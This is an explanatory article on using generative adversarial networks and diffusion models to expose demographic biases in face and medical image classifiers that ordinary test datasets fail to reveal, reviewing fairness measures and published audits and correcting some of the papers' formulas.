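# Using generative adversarial networks to find biases that a dataset does not show

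## How a bias can be missing from a dataset, and what a GAN is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one can produce convincing synthetic data, such as photographs of people who do not exist. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in steps, are now more common for generating images.

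Researchers who study machine learning fairness use GANs to help test whether a classifier or other system, the tested model, treats some groups of people worse than others. Their test data may not include the people or circumstances that would reveal any difference in treatment. A GAN can generate synthetic cases that differ in a chosen way from the source dataset, meaning the original data used to train the tested model or the GAN. The researchers then run the tested model on those cases and examine its errors.

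### Bias in the data and bias in the model

The word "bias" can refer to a model or a dataset, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A model is biased when its errors or outputs differ systematically between groups of people. A dataset is biased when the data themselves are skewed. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls a dataset biased when some combinations of features are disproportionately common, meaning that the features are correlated.

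Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, offer a useful way to tell the two apart. Even a "perfect" model, with no error on its biased training data or on more data of the same kind, would still reflect dataset bias. In one of their medical examples, a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports, and the quality of the labels depends on the language of the report. A classifier that reproduced those labels exactly would make no errors when scored against them, but it would still be wrong more often about one group of patients.

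Dataset bias does not always turn into bias in the model. Jones and Glocker took eleven pairings of a medical image collection with an attribute such as age or sex, and marked 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They then trained classifiers on the corrupted labels and tested them on correct ones. The effect depended on how easily a network could read the group from the image, which they scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, as with sex in chest X-rays, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the score rose, because a model that can recognise the group can learn a separate, faulty rule for it.

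A domain is a setting with its own distribution of data, such as one hospital, one type of camera or one country's population. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the source dataset and that of the setting where people use the model. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists several things that can change: the inputs, the frequency of each label, the relation between input and label, the mix of groups, and the correlation between group and label. Several often change at once.

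### Four measures

Let $Y$ be the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $A$ the group a person belongs to. The simplest measure of bias is the difference in error rates between groups $a$ and $b$, $P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid A=b)$, in percentage points.

Demographic parity ignores the true label and compares only how often each group receives the positive prediction:

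$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages matched. And where the groups really do differ in how often they repay, the measure rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalised odds instead, which requires equal rates among people who share the same true label:

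$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$ this equalises the true positive rate and for $y=0$ the false positive rate.

The choice between these measures matters when a model moves to a new domain. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied what happens when a condition becomes more common in one group but people with and without it look the same as before. They proved that equalised odds then carry over exactly. Demographic parity generally does not, because a group's rate of positive predictions is $\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$, where $\pi$ is the share of the group with the condition and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a test has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. If 20% of each group is ill, 26% of each tests positive. If illness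 in one group rises to 40%, its rate of positive results rises to 42%. This creates a gap of 16 percentage points between the groups, although the TPR and FPR have not changed.

The last measure is how much a model's output changes when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same, such as when the same face is given darker skin. Nobody can compute this from a table of labels, predictions and groups. Hardt and colleagues called measures that need only such a table "oblivious", and showed that no oblivious test can distinguish situations that look identical in the table but arose in different ways. Matched images are an attempt to measure this change directly, using synthetic pictures that are meant to differ only in chosen attributes.

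### Auditing with real photographs

The usual way to look for bias is to collect real data, record each person's group, run the model and compare error rates between groups. The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined commercial software that classifies a face as male or female. It first looked at two existing test collections and found both heavily skewed toward lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender and age. Darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, or about 22 individuals.

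Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It holds the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they picked for the number of women in parliament and for skin types at opposite ends of the range. A dermatologist settled each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification of skin. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the result. In April and May 2017 the pair ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these shares of each group misclassified:

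| Product (2017) | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The rest of the table is hard to guess from the overall figures, or from the figures for skin colour or gender alone. Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so most of its errors were in one combination of skin colour and gender.

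The African and European portraits might differ in quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru also checked the results for the South African members alone, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and covered the widest range of skin types. The pattern held, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and nobody else. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could be as high as roughly 10%, but that is still far below 23.8%. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause. They wrote that darker skin might go together with facial geometries or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the products' training data.

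### Three ways a bias can be absent

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark fixed one fault of the older collections, which had too few darker-skinned women. Having too few people is the simplest reason for a bias not to show. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of some subgroup (people who share one or more attributes). If a test set has five people from that subgroup, the model will make no errors on them about one time in three ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), whereas with 120 it would make about 24 errors. Subgroups shrink quickly as more attributes are combined. If 1,270 people were spread evenly over two sexes, six skin types and six age bands, each combination would have about 18 people.

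*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this problem the resolution limit, the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity under study. It counts only the "significant excess", the distance between zero and the nearest end of the confidence interval around the measured gap, so a gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero. This protects against false alarms but cannot recover a real gap that the sample is too small to show. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns that confidence intervals from the bootstrap, a standard technique that resamples the data many times, are unreliable for extremely small samples.

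Another problem arises when two attributes nearly always occur together, because there may then be plenty of errors to count but no way to tell what causes them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark itself, few of the men have long hair and almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair. Hair length is thus a possible confounder, a feature that varies along with the attribute under study and may be the real cause of a difference. Software that made errors on women with short hair, regardless of their skin tone, could produce a table much like the one above. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor needs a reasonable number of portraits of light-skinned women with short hair, and collecting more portraits from the same parliaments would add very few.

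The third possibility is that the data are ample and well mixed for the place they came from, but the conditions that bring out the bias do not occur there. A made-up case shows how complete the disguise can be. A classifier labels a face "woman" whenever the hair is long. In the source dataset 1% of the women in group A have short hair, and so do 1% of the women in group B. The classifier gets exactly those women wrong, which makes the error rate 1% in both groups and the gap zero. In a new domain 5% of the women in A and 40% of the women in B wear their hair short:

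| | Short hair, group A | Short hair, group B | Errors on women, A | Errors on women, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| New domain | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% | 35 points |

The classifier is the same in both rows. Asiaee and Aryan's guarantee for equalised odds does not apply here, because it assumes that women in group B look the same in both domains, and they do not.

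Sorting the source dataset's errors by hair length would reveal that the classifier fails on every short-haired woman. But an auditor would have to think of checking hair length first, and would have only ten such women in each group if each group has a thousand women. A generator might help by generating many images of short-haired women from group B, which would show how the classifier treats them. These images would not reveal the 35-point gap, because it depends on the 5% and the 40%, which have to come from counting real women in the new domain.

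Researchers have documented real cases of the same kind, mostly in medicine. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on photographs of skin conditions from a service in two US states. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on American patients and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, their conditions occurred in different proportions, and the images also differed, so no single correction would have dealt with all these differences.

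The following year Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, reported a chest X-ray model that wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate on data from Stanford, where it was trained (a gap of 0.1 points). On data from Boston the gap was 3.2 points, with women worse off. They also compared many models across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute. In five of these, the models that were fairer on the source dataset tended to be less fair on data from other places. A fair result on the source dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model will be fair at another hospital. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a system that performs equally well for both sexes in a children's hospital. A general hospital that adopts it would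 need a new audit, but would probably lack the expert labels to carry one out.

That lack is the main argument for synthetic test data. In *Beyond Privacy*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) describe how a generative model could simulate a population for which no data exist, by learning what it can from the source dataset and changing the rest according to stated assumptions. They add that a test on synthetic data is only as reliable as those data, but can still suggest where a model might fail and which real data are worth collecting.

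### How a GAN works

The two networks in a GAN have opposite tasks. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a synthetic image $G(z)$. The discriminator, $D$, receives an image $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. In symbols:

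$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the real data, $p_z$ is the distribution that supplies the random numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a score near 1, and the second is high when it gives synthetic images a score near 0. Training adjusts $D$ to raise $V$ and adjusts $G$ to lower it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the game is called "zero-sum" because the two players' losses always add up to zero, and "minimax" because its solution has a maximisation nested inside a minimisation.

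In practice, the program trains the two networks in turn. It draws a batch of real images and a batch of synthetic ones, adjusts the discriminator to separate them better, then adjusts the generator so that its images score higher, and repeats. Early on, the synthetic images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the formula gives the generator almost no signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start.

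They also worked out where the game ends in the ideal case. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generator's output. The best possible discriminator against a fixed generator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

With that discriminator in place, $V$ reaches its lowest value, $-\log 4$ (about $-1.39$), only when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$. The synthetic images then have exactly the distribution of the real ones, and the discriminator's best output is one half for every image. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and real networks are not guaranteed to reach this minimum. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the problem is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for convergence fail.

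A perfect GAN is more troubling for the study of bias than an imperfect one, because it reproduces its source dataset, including the skew. If 1% of the women in the dataset have short hair, 1% of the synthetic women will too, and an audit on them will find the same gap of zero. A GAN is useful for finding hidden bias only when someone can steer it away from the distribution it learned.

One means of steering is the conditional GAN, which Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed within months of the original. Both networks receive an extra input $y$, such as a class label:

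$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x \mid y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid y)))]$$

The discriminator now judges an image together with its label, so it can reject a realistic image that doesn't match the label. Mirza and Osindero tested the idea by generating each of the ten handwritten digits on request, and presented the results as a proof of concept. With faces, a user could request short-haired faces from group B in whatever number and proportion a test requires. The output still depends on how many such faces were in the training data.

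The other method works on a GAN that has already been trained. The random numbers $z$ are coordinates in the latent space, which *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, describes as the space that the generator maps to images. Nearby points tend to give similar images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two points, one handwritten digit gradually turned into another. In a generator of faces, a step in a suitable direction may lengthen the hair or darken the skin. Such a step often changes something else as well, a tendency called entanglement.

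Both methods can suffer from a fault that Goodfellow and colleagues described in the first GAN paper and called "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it can map many different values of $z$ to the same image, and its output loses the variety of the real data. The usual name is now mode collapse, which also covers the milder case in which the generator drops only the rare kinds of data.

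The training game does little to prevent that milder case. Suppose a generator copies the source dataset perfectly, except that it never produces one kind of picture that makes up 1% of the data. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, its value of $V$ against the best discriminator would be only about 0.007 above the ideal, compared with 1.39 for a generator whose images had nothing in common with the real ones. The images would look excellent, and most summary scores would barely change. Yet the missing 1% could be the short-haired women whom an auditor was using the generator to find.

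## Generating faces by group and searching for failures

An auditor outside the company that runs a face analysis service can usually only send it images and read its answers. Most answers are correct, so an auditor who sends random faces needs many queries to find each failure. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Song and colleagues (2019) proposed using a conditional GAN to find failures more efficiently. Their program generates a synthetic face from a chosen group, sends it to the service, and uses the answer to decide which group to try next. They had to train and check the generator only once, and could then use it to test any number of services without sending anyone's real photograph.

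### Training the generator

McDuff and colleagues started from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. To assign people to groups, they looked up biographies online and extracted each person's nationality and gender with language-processing software. They then kept people from places where United Nations figures showed a fairly homogeneous population. Each of the four groups supplied 2,500 images of men and 2,500 of women:

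| Group | Places | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa | 228 | 135 |
| South Asian | India, Sri Lanka, Pakistan | 162 | 96 |
| Northeast Asian | Japan, China, South Korea, Hong Kong | 275 | 175 |
| White | Australia | 175 | 121 |

The groups have equal numbers of images but small and unequal numbers of people. The 20,000 images show 1,367 people, and the 2,500 images of South Asian women show only 96. Nationality is also only a rough guide to appearance. South Africa supplied 73% of the images in the Black group, yet in *Gender Shades* the South African politicians had the widest range of skin types.

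The generator receives 100 random numbers together with a condition, $\theta$, which specifies one of the eight combinations of group and gender. The condition is a "one-hot" vector, a list of eight numbers in which a single 1 marks the requested combination and the rest are 0. Training began with images of 4×4 pixels and doubled the size in stages up to 128×128. The discriminator had to judge whether an image was real and also identify the combination it showed. With consistent signs, so that each network tries to lower its own loss, the losses are

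$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}[\log(1 - D(G(z,\theta)))] - \mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}[\log C(\theta \mid G(z,\theta))]$$

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}[\log D(G(z,\theta))] - \mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}[\log C(\theta \mid G(z,\theta))]$$

Here $C(\theta \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the discriminator's classifier, which is separate from the tested model, assigns to the requested combination. The published formulas instead use $-\log D(G(z,\theta))$ as the second term of $L_D$, which would reward the discriminator for classifying synthetic images as real. They also include the classification term only in $L_D$, but it belongs in $L_G$ too because the generator minimises the sum of both losses.

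A conditional GAN can produce a man when the condition specifies a woman. To check for this, McDuff and colleagues asked five online workers to judge 400 synthetic faces, 50 for each combination of race and gender. For seven images (1.75%), most of the judges saw a different gender from the one requested, and six of those seven were supposed to be Northeast Asian men. The judges also rated image quality, because a service might make more errors on one group only because its images were worse. Average quality was 3.39 on a scale from 0 (no identifiable face) to 5 (indistinguishable from a photograph), and it varied little between combinations, from 3.20 for White men to 3.58 for Northeast Asian women. The judges did not assess race, so the check does not show how often the generator produced a face from the wrong racial group.

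### Exploring and exploiting

The search method is Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. In each round the program tries to maximise

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_c + \alpha \min_i \lVert \Theta_i - \theta \rVert$$

The failure loss $L_c$ is 1 if the service gets the face wrong and 0 otherwise. The $\Theta_i$ are 50 earlier finds, and the second term is the distance from $\theta$ to the nearest of them.

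The program can determine $L_c$ only after it sends an image, so it models $L$ with a Gaussian process. This statistical model uses the results so far to predict the value at every untested point and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The program picks the point with the greatest expected improvement over the best value so far, generates a face from it, sends the face to the service and updates the model with the response.

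The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between exploiting known weaknesses and exploring for new ones. At $\alpha = 0$ only failures count, and the search may keep returning to the first weak spot it finds, while at $\alpha = 1$ only distance counts. Suppose all the earlier finds came from one combination, and the service always fails on that combination and never on any other. Two different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the known combination scores 0.8 and an untried one 0.28, so the search stays with the known combination. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the scores are 0.4 and 0.85, so it tries a new one.

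McDuff, Cheng and Kapoor (2018), in *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation*, had already used this kind of search on computer-graphics faces, where every adjustable setting multiplies the number of possible images. The GAN offered only eight combinations. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the GAN paper, called the search "most likely an overkill", and an auditor with 400 images could simply test 50 from each combination instead. The small number of combinations also weakens the distance term, which is zero for every possible request once the earlier finds include all eight. The program partly avoided this by searching over lists of eight real numbers and converting each list to the combination whose number was largest, but two lists some distance apart could then lead to the same request.

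### Results for two commercial services

McDuff and colleagues tested services from IBM and SightEngine on two tasks: detecting that an image contains a face, and classifying the face as male or female. These were the error rates:

| Service and task (2019) | All | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, face detection | 8.05% | 16.9% | 7.63% | 3.96% | 3.8% | 11.3% | 2.27% |
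| IBM, gender | 8.26% | 9.00% | 2.13% | 20.0% | 1.87% | 15.8% | 0.27% |
| SightEngine, face detection | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.53% | 0.00% | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| SightEngine, gender | 2.84% | 3.39% | 0.74% | 5.85% | 1.38% | 5.14% | 0.00% |

IBM's service missed Black faces more than four times as often as White ones. Both services classified gender least accurately for Northeast Asian faces and much more accurately for South Asian faces. The South Asian group has darker skin, so skin tone cannot be the whole explanation. McDuff and colleagues also wrote that both services failed at significantly higher rates on African and South Asian faces, but for South Asian faces the table supports this only in IBM's face detection. SightEngine missed only about one face in 750, too few to compare its detection rates between groups.

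In nearly all the gender errors, the services classified men as women, the reverse of the pattern in *Gender Shades*. One possible reason is that companies had improved their products after that audit. Another is the generator, since human judges had also seen some of its Northeast Asian men as women. The table has no figures for combinations such as Northeast Asian men, even though the generator worked with these combinations. If half the Northeast Asian faces were men, and errors on the women were as rare as in the last column, IBM's error rate on Northeast Asian men would have been close to 40%.

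McDuff and colleagues compared the search with random sampling on IBM's service, using 400 images each time, and the search found almost 50% more failures. They tried several values of $\alpha$ and found the most errors at 0.6, which they took as evidence that exploring and exploiting both matter. But their graph comparing the search with random sampling is labelled $\alpha = 1$, the value at which the published formula ignores failures. Either the label or the formula is probably wrong. Under the published formula, 0.6 puts slightly more weight on exploring than on exploiting, but if the program weighted failures by $\alpha$, the reverse would be true.

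A much simpler method could have achieved a similar gain. IBM's two error rates add up to about 25% for Black and Northeast Asian faces and about 16% overall. An auditor who requested faces from only those two groups would therefore expect about 50% more failures than one who sampled all four groups evenly. A small pilot test would probably be enough to identify the two groups.

The reviewer who doubted the search also asked why the program needed a GAN when it could search the real photographs. McDuff and colleagues tried this, and found gender errors at a 16% higher rate with the GAN's images. They explained that the search sometimes used up the real photographs in the regions where the service failed, and had to look elsewhere. A generator can keep producing images in those regions, which is a real but modest advantage.

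They also used the failures as training data. A gender classifier trained on 14,000 images, only 1,000 of which showed Black faces, reached 81% accuracy. Adding 800 synthetic failures raised this to 87%, compared with 92% for a classifier trained on balanced data. They did not report a run with 800 synthetic faces chosen at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search.

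### From the group to the cause

The results identify the groups on which a service fails, but not the feature that causes the failures. When the condition changes from White to Northeast Asian, the generator changes everything that differed between the two sets of training photographs, which may include hairstyle, make-up and lighting as well as the face itself. McDuff and colleagues suggested that a lack of facial hair, men with fringes, and make-up might explain the gender errors on Northeast Asian faces, but their generator could not vary any of these separately. NeurIPS's meta-review (2019) pointed out that the paper was about sampling selection bias, a mismatch between the people in a sample and those in the population. The published version acknowledges this and distinguishes this bias from confounding.

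Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, searched for the feature instead of the group. They looked for the direction in a generator's latent space that most changes the tested model's output, and left it to people to name the attribute afterwards. Their program starts at a random point $z$, takes a series of steps $s_1, \dots, s_N$ along a direction $w$ of length 1, generates an image at each step, and records the probability $P(\hat{t} \mid \cdot)$ that the tested model gives to its target label, such as "male". It then adjusts $w$ to lower the loss

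$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \left| P(\hat{t} \mid G(z + s_{i+1} w)) - P(\hat{t} \mid G(z + s_i w)) \right|$$

which falls as the swings in the output grow. For a gender classifier, the largest swings would come from changing the person's gender, which is no sign of bias. A penalty therefore pushes $w$ towards a right angle with the direction for gender, and with the directions for any biases the auditor already knows about.

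With a GAN trained on faces, this search found that head pose affected a gender classifier. When Li and Xu excluded pose, age, glasses and smiling, it found lighting and baldness. They scored the method by comparing its directions with reference directions for known attributes, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.17 on one face dataset and 0.06 on another. Two random directions in the GAN's 512-dimensional latent space would score about 0.035 on average, so the second result is barely better than chance. Such a search can suggest features nobody had thought to check, but researchers still have to test each suggestion.

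*Latent Imitator* (2023) describes another search of a GAN's latent space, for individual cases where changing a protected attribute, such as sex, changes the decision. The program approximates the tested model's decision boundary in the latent space and moves random points to it in one step, because a slight change near the boundary is more likely to flip the decision. It then tests two candidates for each point. The method needs only the model's outputs, and *FairLint-DL* (2026) lists it among the black-box methods for generating fairness tests.

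### Larger searches since 2024

A guided search is more useful when there are too many conditions to test them all. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) showed this with a diffusion model and pictures of dogs in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*. They combined weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint into 1,032 descriptions, and generated 50 images for each so that they knew in advance which ones the classifier handled worst. This took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Their search found all of the worst 10% of descriptions after testing about 40% of the descriptions, whereas random selection would have found only about 40% of them by then.

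The search learns how each attribute affects accuracy, so it can miss a description that is difficult for a reason unrelated to other descriptions. Le Coz and colleagues warned that an incomplete search is not guaranteed to find every problem. This seriously limits an audit of hidden bias, because a rare subgroup may be one of the descriptions the search misses.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that chooses what to test. The agent, a language model, proposes a feature that the tested model may rely on, then checks by generating and editing images with a text-to-image model rather than a GAN. If new images contradict its conclusion, the agent tries again, for up to ten rounds. Li and colleagues evaluated it on 130 models with deliberately added dependencies, some of them on age or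 gender. For example, one model detected aprons better when women wore them.

The agent did less well when the dependency contradicted a stereotype, as with a model that favoured aprons on men. Li and colleagues thought the language model's own expectations were the likely reason. In a separate test on ten models with two dependencies each, the agent found both in 80% of the models that required both features at once, but in only 20% of those where either feature was enough, probably because it stopped searching once it had found one. An agent can search without a fixed list of attributes, but it is worse at finding the surprising biases that an auditor is most likely to overlook.

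Other recent searches test the image generator itself. *MineTheGap* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to find prompts that expose bias in a text-to-image model. It also balances exploiting and exploring, by keeping and varying the most revealing prompts in each round and adding random new ones so that the search does not get stuck. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) has a similar aim.

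An auditor who can generate enough images may not need a search. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) used diffusion models to create 4,991 synthetic people, balanced across 18 ancestry groups, and ran 689,484 comparisons on eight face recognition systems. A balanced design makes error rates easier to compare than a search does, because a search oversamples failures and so exaggerates how often they occur.

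Geradts also varied the type of image. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs, but on simulated security camera images, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, and European faces had almost none. McDuff and colleagues could not have found such a difference, because none of their eight conditions described image quality. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, also examines combinations of demographic group and image conditions.

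## Changing one attribute while holding the others fixed

Comparing error rates between groups can show which groups a service fails more often, but the difference is only a correlation. To find the cause, an auditor would want two pictures that are identical except for one feature, and real photographs almost never come in such pairs. Some researchers argue that a generator can supply them, which would make experiments possible. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tried this at Google in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, and Balakrishnan and colleagues developed it into a fuller method the following year.

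In an experiment, researchers change one feature and keep the rest the same, whereas in an observational study they study people as they are, along with any confounders. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite as a precedent a 2004 economics field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which tested whether employers prefer applicants called Emily and Greg to applicants called Lakisha and Jamal. They add that knowing the cause of a failure helps engineers fix it. An engineer who knows only that a product fails on dark-skinned women may add more examples of them to the training data, which will help little if the product is reacting to something else.

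Both teams relied on latent directions, along which one attribute changes more than the others. To find such a direction, researchers label many points in the latent space and fit a linear model that predicts the label from the coordinates.

### Editing faces for a smile classifier

Denton and colleagues tested a classifier they had trained to recognise smiles. Their source dataset was CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each marked for the presence or absence of 40 attributes. The classifier was right 89.3% of the time.

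They trained a GAN on the same collection. A generator turns a latent point $z$ into an image but cannot recover the point from an image, so they trained an encoder network to recover $z$ from $G(z)$. They used the encoder to map labelled photographs to points in the latent space. For each attribute, they took 800 points from photographs with it and 800 from photographs without it, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The attribute's direction, $d$, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Smiling is correlated with many other attributes in CelebA, so they included the same proportion of smiling faces in both sets. They also balanced the label "Male".

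Their main measure is the average change in the tested model's output when an image moves one step along $d$:

$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))]$$

Here $f$ is the probability of a smile according to the classifier. An average can hide changes in opposite directions, so they also counted how often the decision flipped each way:

| Change to the face (2019) | "Smiling" became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" became "smiling" |
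|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |

Each figure is a share of the images that initially received the first decision. Facial hair made the classifier more likely to choose "not smiling" and make-up made it more likely to choose "smiling", although the mouths looked nearly the same before and after the edits.

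The classifier's errors on real photographs mostly fit this pattern. It missed 13.0% of smiles on people with goatees and 6.7% on people without them. Among people who were not smiling, it reported a smile on 17.5% of those with lipstick and 12.1% of those without. Age fits less well. Making a face younger pushed the classifier towards "not smiling", yet on real photographs it missed fewer smiles on young people (6.5%) than on older ones (8.2%). Other differences between younger and older celebrities may hide the effect in photographs, or the direction for youth may have changed something besides age.

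The rows of the table are also hard to compare because a step of length 1 doesn't always produce the same amount of visible change. It might add a full goatee but only a trace of make-up. Denton and colleagues checked by eye whether the edits changed the mouth, and left checks by independent raters to future work. Many edits did not change it, but some directions, such as the one for high cheekbones, also altered its shape.

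Denton and colleagues also decided not to edit the attribute "Male". CelebA treats gender as binary and visible in a photograph, and its celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. Moving along the "Male" direction would therefore change several features that viewers commonly read as signs of gender. The researchers thought that publishing such pictures risked endorsing the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They advised others to edit mostly objective features, such as facial hair. Because the study did not edit "Male", it does not directly test whether the classifier treats men and women differently, and readers have to infer this from the results for beards and lipstick.

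### Grids of matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to vary several attributes at once and to have people check every picture. They began by generating 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2, a public generator trained on photographs from Flickr. Online workers rated each face for gender, skin colour, age, hair length, facial hair, make-up and smiling. The researchers did not use an existing classifier for these labels, although it would have been much cheaper, because it might have learned the correlations they wanted to remove, such as the one between short hair and being male, and passed them on to the latent directions.

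From the ratings they fitted a linear model for each attribute $k$, which gives every latent point a score:

$$s_k(z) = \langle n_k, z \rangle + b_k$$

The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, the boundary between, say, lighter and darker skin. The vector $n_k$ is at right angles to this boundary. To build a set of matched images, the program draws a random point and projects it onto the first attribute's hyperplane, then the second's, and so on, repeating the cycle until the point lies on all of them at once. This took fewer than 50 rounds. The resulting point, $z_0$, is neutral in every chosen attribute. The program then moves to the scores $c_k$ that it wants:

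$$z = z_0 + \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\langle v_k, n_k \rangle}\, v_k$$

The simplest choice of direction $v_k$ is $n_k$ itself, but moving along it usually changes other attributes too, because the vectors for different attributes are usually not at right angles. Suppose that the vectors for hair length and gender both have length 1 and that their inner product is 0.5. A step along $n_{\text{hair}}$ that changes the hair score by 1 then changes the gender score by 0.5. Orthogonalisation removes this overlap by replacing $n_{\text{hair}}$ with $v = n_{\text{hair}} - 0.5\,n_{\text{gender}}$. The inner product of $v$ with $n_{\text{gender}}$ is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so moving along $v$ leaves the gender score unchanged. Its inner product with $n_{\text{hair}}$ is 0.75, so the same change in the hair score requires a longer step.

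Orthogonalisation stopped faces from looking more masculine when the hair was shortened. It barely changed the directions for skin colour, which were already nearly at right angles to the rest. But it holds constant only the scores of labelled attributes. The generator can still change other attributes, and it tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into women.

For the main experiment, the program made 1,000 grids of eight faces. Each grid showed every combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and a male or female appearance, while the general character of the face stayed the same. Five workers rated every image for each of the seven attributes and for how fake it looked. Including the first 5,000 faces, there were $13{,}000 \times 8 \times 5 = 520{,}000$ ratings. The workers needed about ten hours, and the ratings would have cost about $6,200 at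 1.2 cents each.

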